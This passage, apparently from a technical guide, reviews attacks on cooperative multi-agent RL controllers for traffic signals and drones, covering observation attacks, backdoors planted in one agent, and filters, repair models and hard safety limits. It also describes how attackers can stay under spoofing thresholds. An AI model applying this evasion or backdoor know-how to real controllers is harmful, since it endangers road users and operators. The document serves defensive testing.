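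Andam and colleagues tested both attacks in 22 simulated tasks: ten in which agents collect food on a grid, six with warehouse robots and six StarCraft battles. They compared the attacks with an attacker who had also recorded the agents' actions and trained a copy of their policy. One of the new attacks matched or outperformed that attacker in six of the ten food tasks. In five of the six battles, Misalign outperformed that attacker at many error sizes. The Hadamard attack was less consistent and barely improved on random noise in three battles.

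Misalign needed observations from only 1,000 steps for a strong attack, and collecting more did not reliably improve it. A traffic signal that makes one decision every ten seconds would produce that much data in under three hours. An agency should not rely much on keeping its data secret, just as it should not rely much on keeping the policy's weights secret in the case of the Cologne junction.

The researchers also measured delay, which a total score can hide. In the worst-affected food task, the largest errors made episodes 286% longer. With the smallest errors reported, episodes ranged from 6% shorter to 34% longer across the ten tasks. Traffic and delivery operators would care about such delays even if every car and parcel eventually arrived.

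These attackers can move any input of any agent up or down, which a real attacker usually can't. At the Cologne junction, attacks with similar freedom led to an average wait more than three times as long as realizable changes did. Testers should therefore repeat Misalign with an attacker that can only add to the queue counts. Drones are more likely to get conflicting information from late messages than from spoofing, so testers should include late messages even if they rule out this attacker.

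The team did not always do much better when fewer agents were attacked. Misalign's prediction network also identifies the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others', and Andam and colleagues targeted those agents. When they chose the Hadamard attack's targets the same way, the score fell an average of 11.5 percentage points further than with random targets in the food tasks, and about 6 points further in the other two groups. Tests that corrupt a randomly chosen agent may therefore miss the most damaging case.

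### A backdoor in one agent

The attacks described so far start after training, but an attacker who can interfere with training may plant a backdoor. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) assumed an attacker, perhaps a contractor, who could retrain one member of an otherwise clean team. The trigger was a short sequence of movements by an opposing unit rather than a single unusual observation.

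The researchers tested the backdoor in StarCraft battles with eight agents. The team won 95.6% of its battles without the backdoor. With the backdoor in one agent, it won about 92% when the trigger was absent and about 8% when the trigger occurred. The attack success rate, measured as the fall from the clean win rate divided by that rate, was 91.6%. It was 90.7% with a second training method.

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to three training methods on three StarCraft maps. When triggered, the backdoor cut the win rate by 81% to 100% of its clean value, compared with at most about 7% when it was not triggered. The attack also lowered the team's score in a pursuit game. Two detection methods designed for ordinary neural networks failed to separate triggered data from clean data. Neither study included traffic or drone tasks.

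A performance test is therefore a poor way to find a backdoor. To reliably distinguish a 92% win rate from 95.6%, a tester would need a clean team for comparison and more than 700 battles with each team. Random scenarios are also unlikely to contain a trigger of several movements in the right order and place. These results support the earlier advice to control who can change the training data and the policy.

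Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look for changes in the agent's choices instead of searching for the trigger. Their defence compares the probability $p_k$ that the policy now gives each action with its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose a signal agent with two phases normally gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the drift is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4, compared with an average of about 1 in clean runs. To judge a whole run, the single-agent version combines the average drift with the share of unusual scores and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 95% of those from clean runs.

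This can sometimes reveal a backdoor before its trigger occurs, because learning two conflicting tasks can change how the policy normally acts. Backdoored policies had more widely spread drift scores than clean ones in the video game Breakout, but unusually concentrated scores in simulated sumo wrestling. An alarm that responds only to high drift could miss a backdoored policy whose scores are concentrated.

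BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the policy runs. After several high scores in a row, the single-agent version sometimes replaces the chosen action with the most common action at the same step in clean runs. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that the system outperformed earlier defences in single-agent, cooperative and competitive tests, without retraining.

The replacement rule would need work before real-world use. For a traffic signal, choosing the most common phase at each step amounts to running a fixed-time plan. For a drone, repeating an action recorded when the surrounding airspace was empty could cause a collision. The defence also needs records from clean runs, which a buyer may not have. Snow or a blocked lane could also change an uncompromised agent's choices, so a tester should measure how often such conditions trigger false alarms.

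### Training against an adversary

Developers can use the same attacks to harden a team. In *minimax training*, a learner tries to raise the reward while an adversary tries to lower it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat{\pi} \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

The learner's policy is $\pi$, the adversary's is $\hat{\pi}$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of things the adversary may do. The drone study by Zongo and colleagues replaced the adversary's search with a formula for the worst false positions.

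Training against an adversary works best when the adversary can do only limited harm. An adversary that controls a teammate may be able to make success impossible, leaving the learner nothing to learn from. The table shows this for two crossing drones, where the team scores 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a near mid-air collision and −1 for a deliberate collision.

| The adversary's drone | Learner slows | Learner holds its speed |
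|---|---|---|
| Slows | 0 | 1 |
| Holds its speed | 1 | 0 |
| Steers into the learner | −1 | −1 |

The adversary always steers into the learner. The learner then scores −1 whatever it does, so training favors neither action. If both drones train against each other in this way, both can learn to sabotage their shared task.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer and colleagues avoid this by requiring the adversary to remain *rational*, meaning that its policy must be the best choice with at least one possible partner. Slowing is the best choice when the partner holds its speed, and holding speed is best when the partner slows. Steering into the other drone is never the best choice, so the rule excludes it. The adversary can still slow when the learner expects it to hold its speed, and the learner can respond by watching what its partner does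 before committing.

In the training method *rational policy gradient*, the adversary trains to succeed with a separate partner, called a manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave in ways that lead the adversary to pick up habits that clash with the learner's. The method never rewards the adversary directly for lowering the learner's score. The researchers tested it in games, not in traffic or drone tasks.

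The rule prepares a team for a competent but unfamiliar partner, such as a neighbouring junction with a newly retrained policy or another company's delivery drone. The team is still unprepared for a hijacked drone that steers into others, because the training excludes that behaviour.

Another option is to let the adversary act only some of the time. Suppose the other drone normally holds its speed but steers into the learner in 20% of encounters. The learner's average score is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it slows and 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 if it holds its speed, so it can again learn that slowing is better. The developer has to choose the percentage, and a team trained at 20% may fail against a member that is hostile all the time.

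### Does robustness carry over?

A team trained against one disturbance will eventually meet others. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in 82,620 simulated experiments in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Of their 18 tasks, six involve small groups of quadrotor drones, six robot hands and three power grids. The other three involve traffic, but only one has signals, on an artificial grid of 25 junctions. In the other two, vehicles follow one another at a safe distance.

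The researchers trained three multi-agent methods with 34 combinations of settings, changing one setting at a time from a common default. They then tested the trained policies under 13 disturbances, of which six corrupted the agents' observations, six corrupted their actions and one changed the environment. The observation and action disturbances ranged from random errors to learned attacks, and affected either every agent slightly or one agent more heavily.

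They measured *robustness*, the team's performance while a disturbance continues, separately from *resilience*, its performance after the disturbance ends, because the two can differ. In one task, two drones with corrupted observations reached the right area but could not settle on their targets, then recovered once the errors stopped. In another, two drones reached a shared target despite extra obstacles but overshot it when they started close to it, as they might after a disturbance, so a test that stops when the disturbance ends would miss this problem.

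Teams that cooperated well in normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but the relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness does not carry over from one type of disturbance (to observations, actions or the environment) to another, or between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to the whole team. They cite M3DDPG, an early minimax method, whose agents learned to withstand small disturbances to the whole team but failed when one agent suffered a large one.

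Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion, though the gap is slight. Results correlated less between types of disturbance than within a type, but a lower correlation does not mean that hardening against one type never helps with another. The environment tests are also hard to interpret because some of the changes altered the reward for a collision or the length of an episode instead of anything physical. The study is still a good reason to test each disturbance separately.

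In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one ordinary training setting affected results more than changing the training method. The table lists the clearest average effects.

| Choice | Average effect | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best version from training, not the last | Better | Robustness can keep changing after normal performance settles |
| Let the critic learn faster than the policy | Better | The policy can rely on more accurate value estimates |
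| Use "leaky ReLU" units, which pass on a weak signal where standard ones pass none | Better | Inactive units may switch on unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions |
| Explore more during training (the two PPO-based methods) | Better | Agents experience more situations |
| Share one network among all agents | Worse | Agents in different roles need different rules |
| Estimate advantages by blending predictions over many steps (GAE) | Worse | Irregular rewards may magnify prediction errors |
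| Rescale value estimates during training (PopArt) | Worse | Rescaling may be unnecessary when rewards keep a stable scale |

When the researchers analysed the settings in combination, they found that sharing a network, though harmful in some cases, helped teams whose members had similar roles. This fits the result from the Bristol corridor, whose junctions had different roles.

Choosing the best settings for each task improved normal performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably overstated, because Li, Mao and colleagues chose the settings by their combined results on the same three measures. They also used those measures to choose which version from training to keep, so the chosen version could hardly score worse than the last one. A developer should choose settings using one set of disturbances and report results on another.

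The same settings also improved the robustness of ERNIE, an existing method for hardening multi-agent teams, by 66% on average. A fair test of adversarial training must therefore compare the hardened team with an ordinary team whose settings were tuned as carefully. Otherwise, the developer may attribute gains to adversarial training that better settings alone would have produced.

### Testing each team against every threat

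For the hypothetical corridor of four junctions, a developer could train one group of teams normally, one with false vehicle reports, one with failed detectors and one with both. The tester would then expose every team to all the threats, including a compromised junction, which no team was trained on. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. Each is the longest wait in seconds, and the limit is 180.

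| Training | No disturbance | False reports | Two failed detectors | Compromised junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 260 | 210 | 240 |
| False reports | 105 | 150 | 290 | 235 |
| Failed detectors | 100 | 250 | 160 | 245 |
| Both | 115 | 165 | 170 | 230 |

Training with false reports alone makes the corridor perform worse when detectors fail, perhaps because the agents have learned to discount sudden changes in the counts. A developer who tested only false reports would choose that team and miss this problem. Training with both false reports and detector failures keeps the longest wait within the limit for both threats, but lengthens it by 20 seconds on a normal day.

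The full test has 141 conditions: one with no disturbance, 16 with false reports on a different approach, 120 involving a different pair of detectors, and four with an attacker controlling a different junction. Running every condition with four kinds of training, five teams of each kind and eight traffic patterns takes 22,560 runs, or about 12 hours on the 32-core computer. The tester must also train 80 attackers, one for each junction in each of the 20 teams.

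No team in the example meets the limit when a junction is compromised. The developer could add that attacker to the training, but should then train new attackers against the retrained teams before trusting the result. If a compromised junction can still hold a side street at red for four minutes, the signal equipment has to enforce a limit that no agent can override.

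## Checking and repairing data before the controller uses it

Hardening a policy doesn't stop false data from reaching it, so an agency can also check each vehicle report before the controller uses it, and discard or repair any that look wrong. The equipment checks the report's signature, then its content, and may then reconstruct the traffic state from the remaining data.

### What a signature proves

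A connected vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second. In the United States, the IEEE 1609.2 standard sets out how to secure these messages. The vehicle signs each message with a private key, a secret number stored in its radio unit, and supplies a certificate. Roadside equipment uses the certificate to check the signature, which confirms that the certificate's holder produced the message and that nobody has altered it. The certificate also lists what its holder may send, according to US Department of Transportation (USDOT) training material. Rochester Institute of Technology's *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026) lists the 2022 edition of the standard as current, with a new draft nearly complete.

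*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the US system that issues the certificates. A single permanent certificate would let anyone with a receiver track a car, so each vehicle switches between *pseudonym certificates*, which do not reveal its identity. An early version had a separate certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 per vehicle. Most people drive so little that more than 95% would have gone unused, so the designers instead recommended at least 20 certificates a week, all valid at the same time.

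One radio unit can therefore hold the 20 valid identities needed for the smaller attack in Saleh and colleagues' Cologne study. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone who compromises one device could pose as several (a *Sybil attack*). They assume that secure hardware protects the keys, but an attacker who controls the unit's software might still get it to sign false messages.

The junction cannot easily detect when one car uses several pseudonyms at once, because the system deliberately stops outsiders from linking them. Vehicles that request signal priority use identity certificates instead, according to the University of Virginia. If every car had to use one, the junction could count each car once, but it could also track every car.

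Even a car with a single certificate can send a false report, because its unit signs whatever position it is given. A wrong position from a faulty satellite receiver gets the same valid signature as a correct one. Brecht and colleagues list "authenticated bogus messages" among the threats to their system. However, their risk assessment covered only driver warnings, not traffic management, so an agency cannot use it as evidence that signal control is safe.

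Their remedy is *revocation*. Devices report suspicious messages to a central authority, which can add the sender to a list of devices for others to ignore. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) points out that a misbehaving vehicle's credentials keep working until they are revoked, and suggests that vehicles contact the credential system once or a few times a day. The congestion attacks on I-SIG, the signal system described earlier, took about 18 minutes to build up. The junction therefore needs its own checks to stop a first attack, although revocation may prevent a second.

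### Twenty vehicles in ten seconds

USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024) describes *misbehaviour detection* as a search for abnormal message content, whether deliberate or accidental. There is no single agreed method. The simplest is a *plausibility check*, which would flag a car that appears to travel 300 miles in ten seconds (Rochester Institute of Technology's example). Other methods keep a trust score for each vehicle or let nearby vehicles vote to exclude one. Voting is risky when vehicles use pseudonyms, because one compromised unit might cast 20 votes.

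For a traffic signal, the most useful checks concern the queue. Suppose 20 new vehicles appear on one lane within ten seconds. Cars that follow one another at speed $v$ keep a gap that depends on the driver's reaction time $\tau$ and the spacing $d$ between stopped cars. The time between one car and the next is

$$h = \tau + \frac{d}{v}$$

*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, gives typical values of 1.0 to 1.7 seconds for $\tau$ and 6.0 to 9.6 metres for $d$. At 50 kilometres per hour, the midpoints of these ranges give one vehicle every 1.9 seconds, or about 1,900 vehicles an hour. This is close to a typical lane's *saturation flow*, the rate at which a queue crosses the stop line on green.

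At saturation flow, about five cars pass in ten seconds, and no more than seven pass even with the shortest values in both ranges. A limit of seven would therefore flag a count of twenty in ten seconds, which amounts to 7,200 vehicles an hour, nearly four times the saturation flow. The check needs an exception for when a radio link recovers from an outage, because every car already waiting then appears at once.

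An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it. If two real cars arrive every ten seconds, the attacker can add five false ones in each ten-second interval, for a total of 20 false cars after 40 seconds. The Cologne controller would make only four decisions before the false queue was as long as in the sudden attack.

Three other checks concern how cars arrive and leave. A queue should shrink on green. A detector at the lane entrance should count at least as many cars as the reports show arriving (it may count more, because some cars have no transmitter). Every car that leaves an approach should appear on one of the junction's exit roads. The table assumes working detectors and valid signatures.

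| Check | 20 false vehicles in 10 seconds | 20 false vehicles in 40 seconds, which stay on green | 20 false vehicles in 40 seconds, which "leave" on green | 20 real cars stuck behind a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue grows by at most 7 in 10 seconds | Flagged | Missed | Missed | Accepted |
| Queue shrinks on green | Flagged | Flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
| Entrance detector agrees | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Accepted |
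| Exit roads agree | Missed | Missed | Flagged | Accepted |

The entrance detector is the only check that gets all four cases right, because it measures the cars independently of the reports. But Stern and Kiani assume an attacker who can also falsify data from loop detectors and cameras, and an attacker who reaches the link that carries both the reports and the detector data could make the two agree. Detectors also break down often, so the check needs a rule for when the detector is in doubt. Counts from the next junction's exit can help, if the agency allows for cars that park or turn off on the way.

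### Checking cars beyond the camera's range

Roadside cameras can replace the entrance detector, but they typically see about 100 metres, while vehicle radios reach more than 300, so an attacker can report false cars beyond the camera's view. Shen and colleagues extend the check to that area by using the gap formula to predict where each car should be, given the car in front. The further a report is from the prediction, the more suspicious it is. For each of the five most suspicious cars, the system recalculates the signal plan without that car and flags it if the predicted total delay drops enough.

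They tested the method on I-SIG at one simulated junction. When every car was connected, it caught every attack without a false alarm. When only some cars were connected, the attacker used a different attack, which inflated the estimated queue. With a quarter of cars connected, the method caught 95.4% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 7%, but only 69.6% at 1%. Some false alarms came from honest drivers who had stopped in an empty lane while waiting to merge into the next one.

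A 7% false-alarm rate is too high because, at one check every 40 seconds, it would produce about 150 false alarms a day at a single junction. If the checks were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to less than one a day and still catch about 87% of attacks. They probably are not independent, since a driver waiting to merge may still be there at the next check.

The method would also need changes for a learned controller. It took up to about 15 seconds on a small computer, plus a 6-second wait for more camera images. That fits within I-SIG's shortest stage, which lasts 22 seconds, but an agent that decides every ten seconds could act twice before the result arrived. A learned policy may not predict total delay, so the designer would need another way to measure each car's influence.

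A controller can also limit the effect of false reports without identifying them. I-SIG estimates the queue from the last connected car, so one false report can lengthen the estimate. *Secure Connected Vehicle-based Traffic Signal Systems Against Data Spoofing Attacks* proposes making a separate estimate from each car's report and combining them in a way that limits the weight of extreme values. If five cars give estimates of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 50, the mean is 25.6 but the median is 20.

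In simulations of a single lane, the method cut the attackers' effect on the estimate by 86.6% with one attacker, 79.3% with two and 70.4% with three. It stopped helping when attackers outnumbered honest connected cars, so it is a poor defence against a compromised unit with 20 identities.

### Reconstructing the traffic state

Rejecting a false report leaves a gap in the observation. *State recovery* fills it with an estimate instead of a zero, so the controller can continue unchanged.

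*DiffLight* (2024) applied diffusion models, best known for generating images, to signal control with missing data. *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to handle attacks as well as missing data, using a repair model that learns while the system runs. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that trains in advance on data from several cities.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the researchers take a clean traffic state $x_0$ and add random noise $\epsilon$ in many small steps. After $t$ steps, the state is

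$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise builds up. The network learns to estimate the noise. With its estimate $\hat\epsilon$, it can work back to the clean state:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose a lane's reading is 1.0, on a scale where 1 means 20 cars, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64 and the estimated noise is 0.6. The clean value is then (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.8, or 16 cars. The model moves to a lower noise level, estimates again and repeats until no noise remains. MDRC speeds up this process by skipping most of the steps. Its network also receives recent traffic states and the previous signal phase, which help it estimate the likely queue. When sensors are missing, it keeps the working sensors' readings and fills in only the rest.

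To transfer between cities, MDRC uses a form of *meta-learning* called Reptile, which looks for starting weights that a new city can adapt quickly. It trains a copy of the shared weights $\theta$ briefly on each city's data, which gives adapted weights $\phi_i$, then moves the shared weights part of the way towards their average:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\phi_i - \theta)$$

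If a weight of 1.0 becomes 1.4 after training on one city and 1.2 after training on another, a step size $\mu$ of 0.1 moves the original weight to 1.03. The model can then run in a new city as it is, or after further training on 50 or 100 samples.

MDRC assumes that another system has already flagged the data as unreliable, since it does not detect attacks itself. In the attack experiments, the researchers applied it directly to corrupted observations, so they did not test how a detector's mistakes would affect the results.

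### What MDRC recovered in simulation

Li, Liu and colleagues tested MDRC on seven traffic datasets from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, with 12 to 192 junctions. They added it to several controllers, including Advanced-CoLight, whose learned agents exchange information, and Advanced-MPLight, whose agents share a policy. They report that average travel time was 6.77% lower under attack and 12.75% lower with missing sensors.

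These percentages compare MDRC with RobustLight, not with no repair or with clean data. The largest gain under attack, 26.18%, is the drop in average trip time from 388 seconds with RobustLight to 286 with MDRC. Without repair, the average was 521 seconds.

The rows below show the range of results, in seconds of average travel time, with a fixed-time plan for comparison.

| Network and controller | Corruption | Fixed-time | No repair | RobustLight | MDRC |
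|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1, Advanced-CoLight | Errors chosen to lower the controller's estimated value | 428 | 521 | 388 | 286 |
| Jinan 2, Advanced-CoLight | Errors chosen to change the controller's action | 369 | 630 | 278 | 286 |
| Jinan 2, max-pressure | Random errors | 369 | 307 | 307 | 321 |
| Hangzhou 1, Advanced-MPLight | East and west sensors missing | 496 | 868 | 825 | 395 |
| Jinan 2, max-pressure | East and west sensors missing | 369 | 1,210 | 756 | 912 |

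Repair can make performance worse, as the third row shows. The last row shows a more serious problem. MDRC saved about 300 seconds compared with no repair, but a fixed-time plan would have been more than twice as fast. With half the sensors missing, MDRC beat the fixed-time plan in 9 of the 15 combinations of controller and dataset from Jinan and Hangzhou. An agency should therefore compare repair with both doing nothing and switching to a simpler controller.

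One test, which moved MDRC to an eight-junction network in Cologne and a different simulator, SUMO, does include a result with clean data. Under a learned controller, random errors raised regular vehicles' average travel time from 54.4 seconds to 67.5. After training on 50 local samples, MDRC reduced it to 62.2 seconds, reversing about 40% of the increase.

The New York tests suggest that coordination can spread repair errors. On one of the two datasets, with a quarter of the sensor data missing, MDRC did worse than RobustLight without local training but slightly better with it. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that errors from poorly reconstructed junctions may have spread through Advanced-CoLight, which combines information from neighbouring junctions. A tester should therefore run the earlier test of how damage spreads between junctions both with and without repair.

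### Real sensors and a real signal controller

The researchers also tested MDRC on an hour of real measurements from 12 detector channels at one junction, hiding half the channels and having MDRC estimate them from the rest. Its estimates followed the hidden measurements much better than leaving the gaps unfilled did, and local training improved them further. This shows the method can work on real traffic data, although no controller acted on the estimates.

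In a separate hardware test at one junction, four roadside radars sent data through a roadside computer to a server, which recommended phases to a commercial signal controller. The controller still enforced the timing rules. Over 9.16 hours, the system produced a decision in 32,319 of the 32,388 one-second cycles counted (99.79%) and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan.

The run tested whether the parts could work together continuously. It did not measure how well MDRC repaired faulty data or whether traffic improved. The reported processing time of about 38 milliseconds per cycle is the sum of two separate measurements, 28 for MDRC and 10 for the rest of the system.

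MDRC's clearest advantage over RobustLight is its speed. In simulation, MDRC cut the time to remove errors by 87.9% and the time to fill in missing data by 91.9%. With half the sensors missing in Jinan, it took 86 milliseconds, compared with 998 for RobustLight, which is nearly all of a one-second cycle. The difference matters less at a junction that makes a decision every ten seconds, but a faster model lets one server handle more junctions.

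RobustLight's learning during operation may also create a security problem, because an attacker active at that time could cause the model to treat false traffic as normal. MDRC does not learn continuously, but an agency that trains it on local samples still has to make sure those samples are clean.

### False alarms

The researchers tested MDRC with a detector that missed some failures. With half the sensor data missing in Jinan, average travel time was 704 seconds without repair, 485 when the detector found 60% of the missing channels and 386 when it found 80%. Repair can therefore help even when detection is incomplete. But the detector never flagged a working channel, so the test did not measure the effect of false alarms.

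A false alarm replaces an accurate count with an estimate. Whether the repair is worth using depends on how often the data are really bad. If $p$ is the share of decisions with bad data, $D$ the share of these that the detector catches and $F$ its false-alarm rate, repair helps on average when

$$p\,D\,g > (1-p)\,F\,c$$

Suppose a justified repair saves $g = 50$ seconds of delay, a needless one causes $c = 5$ seconds, and the data check catches 95% of bad data with a 7% false-alarm rate. Repair then helps only if more than about 0.7% of decisions have bad data, or roughly ten minutes a day. Broken traffic sensors could easily cause that much bad data at many junctions, but attacks probably would not. An agency may therefore want to repair missing data automatically but require stronger evidence before replacing data that merely look suspicious.

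To measure $c$, a tester can switch the repair on while all the data are accurate and see how much delay it adds.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Two of the attacks on MDRC used the controller's responses to choose harmful errors. They did not take account of the repair model, so they do not show what an attacker who knows about it could do. The stricter test treats the repair model $F_\theta$ and the policy $\pi$ as one system and searches for the false data $\delta$ that cause the most delay when the controller acts on

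$$\pi(F_\theta(o+\delta))$$

The search should allow only changes an attacker could make in practice. The MDRC experiments used random or calculated errors that could raise or lower many inputs, unlike an attack that adds 20 false vehicles to one lane. A diffusion model may remove scattered noise well but leave in a false queue that resembles an ordinary rush hour. The tester should also add false vehicles slowly, because MDRC relies on recent traffic states, and a gradual attack could corrupt those states too.

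An attacker might also set off the detector on purpose. If a few obviously false reports cause the system to discard every report from an approach, the attacker can easily replace good data with an estimate. A tester should mix false reports with accurate ones and check how many of the accurate ones the system keeps.

### Reconstruction that hides a real incident

A model trained on ordinary traffic may treat a real emergency as a data error. Suppose a crash blocks a lane on a 150-metre road that holds 20 cars, and 18 cars are waiting instead of the usual six. The queue does not shrink when the light is green, so a plausibility check flags it, and the repair model replaces the count of 18 with 7. The agent at the previous junction then keeps sending cars into a road that is almost full.

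None of the MDRC experiments included a blocked lane. Li, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the overall distribution of recovered states can differ from that of true states, but a model can closely match the usual mix of traffic and still be wrong about a rare crash.

Based on the table of checks, the system should keep the original count when the entrance detector confirms that the cars are real, even if the queue is not moving. It should also show staff both the original and the repaired data, and raise an alarm when they differ sharply. To test this safeguard, an engineer can repeat every blocked-lane test from the earlier plan with repair switched on and record the largest gap between the true and repaired queues.

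Some gaps cannot be filled reliably. If all the sensors on an approach fail, a queue of 3 vehicles and a queue of 15 may both fit the remaining data. A diffusion model can produce several reconstructions from different random starts, and the designer can check whether the policy chooses the same signal phase for each one. If it does not, the data are too poor for the learned controller to make that decision.

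## Hard limits and fallback controllers

Another system should be able to override a learned controller when its data are too poor, an attacker controls one of its agents, or it issues a dangerous command. Long before machine learning, signal engineers addressed part of this problem by building limits into roadside equipment that apply no matter which software chooses the phases. Drone engineers are now applying the same idea to flight.

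### What signal equipment refuses to do

A learned agent only requests a phase. The signal controller, a separate computer in a roadside cabinet, determines whether and when that phase appears. It enforces the minimum greens, clearance times and permitted phase changes in its program. TS 2, a standard from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, is widely used for this equipment in the US, and Al Rafi and colleagues cite it for the rules in their *Sim2Signal* benchmark. In Europe, EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers.

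A *conflict monitor* checks the signal controller by comparing the lights actually showing with a list of movements that may be green together. If two greens conflict, it switches the junction to flashing lights. *Part 4G Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, in the US federal manual on traffic signals, requires every signal to have an independent flasher and a conflict monitor circuit that can start it. *Chapter 3 Signals*, from Florida's transport department (FDOT), forbids an ordinary change from green to red without amber but lets the monitor start flashing at any time. *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), recommends flashing red on every approach after a malfunction, so that all drivers must stop before entering.

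The monitor protects against a bad policy, a compromised agent or a wiring fault because it doesn't need to identify the cause of a conflict. But it depends on its list, which an engineer has to recheck whenever the phases change. Flashing is a last resort because a busy junction handles far less traffic when every driver has to stop.

### Harmful timing that breaks no rule

A conflict monitor would not have detected the Cologne attack, because all eight phases available to Saleh and colleagues' agent were free of conflicts. The false reports only changed how much green time each approach received.

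The longest red that a signal program's limits allow depends on the order of its phases. Suppose a junction has four phases in a fixed order, each with a maximum green of 60 seconds, and every change takes 5 seconds. The longest red is then 3 × 60 + 4 × 5 = 200 seconds. Reducing the maximum green to 50 seconds reduces the longest red to 170 seconds. But if the agent can choose any phase next, it can alternate between two phases forever, and the maximum green does not limit how long the other two wait.

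A timer can provide that protection without a detector, because it only measures how long each phase has been red, but it has to act early. Suppose the minimum green is 7 seconds and a phase is waiting behind one that has just turned green and two others that are overdue. Each of those three takes at least 12 seconds, including the change, so the waiting phase stays red for at least another 36 seconds. The timer therefore has to intervene by 144 seconds to keep every red within 180. This still protects only the first car in the queue, since cars farther back may need several greens.

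### Action masking and its costs

In *Sim2Signal*, the signal equipment drops a request for a forbidden phase and holds the current phase, even if another permitted phase would be better. Suppose holding the current phase has an estimated value of −124, a permitted turning phase has −115 and a forbidden phase has −108. The agent requests the forbidden phase because its estimated value is highest, and the equipment holds the current phase instead of switching to the turning phase.

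*Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{legal}}(t)} Q(o_t,a)$$

The agent now requests the turning phase. For a policy that produces probabilities, the mask sets those of forbidden phases to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If four phases have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 and the third is forbidden, the others become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

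Al Rafi and colleagues combined masking with three other methods, and it further reduced the losses of each. They did not test masking alone, so its benefit without the other methods is unknown. An agent trained without a mask may overestimate the value of a phase because it expects to follow it with a change that the mask forbids. Developers should therefore train the agent with the same mask that it will use on the street.

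The mask restricts the agent's choices. In the benchmark's strictest setting, each phase has only one permitted successor, so the agent can choose only when to move on. An engineer must also update the mask whenever the signal program changes. For drones, a mask that rules out every speed change likely to cause a conflict may leave no action available, so the designer has to specify what happens then.

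Masking can also hide a fault. If a compromised agent keeps requesting forbidden phases, the mask replaces them and the log looks normal unless the software also records the agent's original choices. The mask usually runs on the same computer as the policy, so an attacker who controls that computer can switch it off. Masking can therefore help performance, but it can't replace the signal controller's own limits.

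### Run-time assurance for drones

A drone has no list of conflicting greens, so its limits have to come from its position, speed and surroundings. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), also known as F3269, describes how to enforce such limits on software that engineers have not assured by accepted aviation methods, including machine learning. The standard calls this software the *complex function* and surrounds it with four assured parts:

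- The *input manager* checks incoming data before the other parts use them.
- The *safety monitor* checks the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- The *switch* determines which function's commands reach the aircraft.
- The *recovery function* keeps the aircraft in a safe state, for example by levelling off or landing.

The standard's first edition, published in 2017, followed work at NASA on a system with several monitors. That system included rules for when to put safety ahead of the mission and human life ahead of the aircraft.

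*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the standard's second edition. The four parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. This still saves work, because a rule for stopping a drone is much easier to verify than a neural network.

They also require that, in every situation where the complex function may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation in that situation. Hovering, for instance, fails as a recovery function when the wind is faster than the drone's top speed. It also prevents only collisions caused by the drone's own motion, so a compromised drone could still fly into one that has stopped. A delivery fleet that has to survive a compromised member therefore needs a recovery function that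 moves the other drones out of its way.

### Leaving time to recover

A monitor that waits until a drone reaches the edge of its approved airspace is too late. If the drone flies straight towards the boundary at speed $v$, the monitor has to switch at a distance of at least

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

Here $\tau$ is the total delay before braking starts, $a$ is the deceleration and $e$ is the largest position error. The delay includes the time between checks and the time to process the data, operate the switch and start the recovery function.

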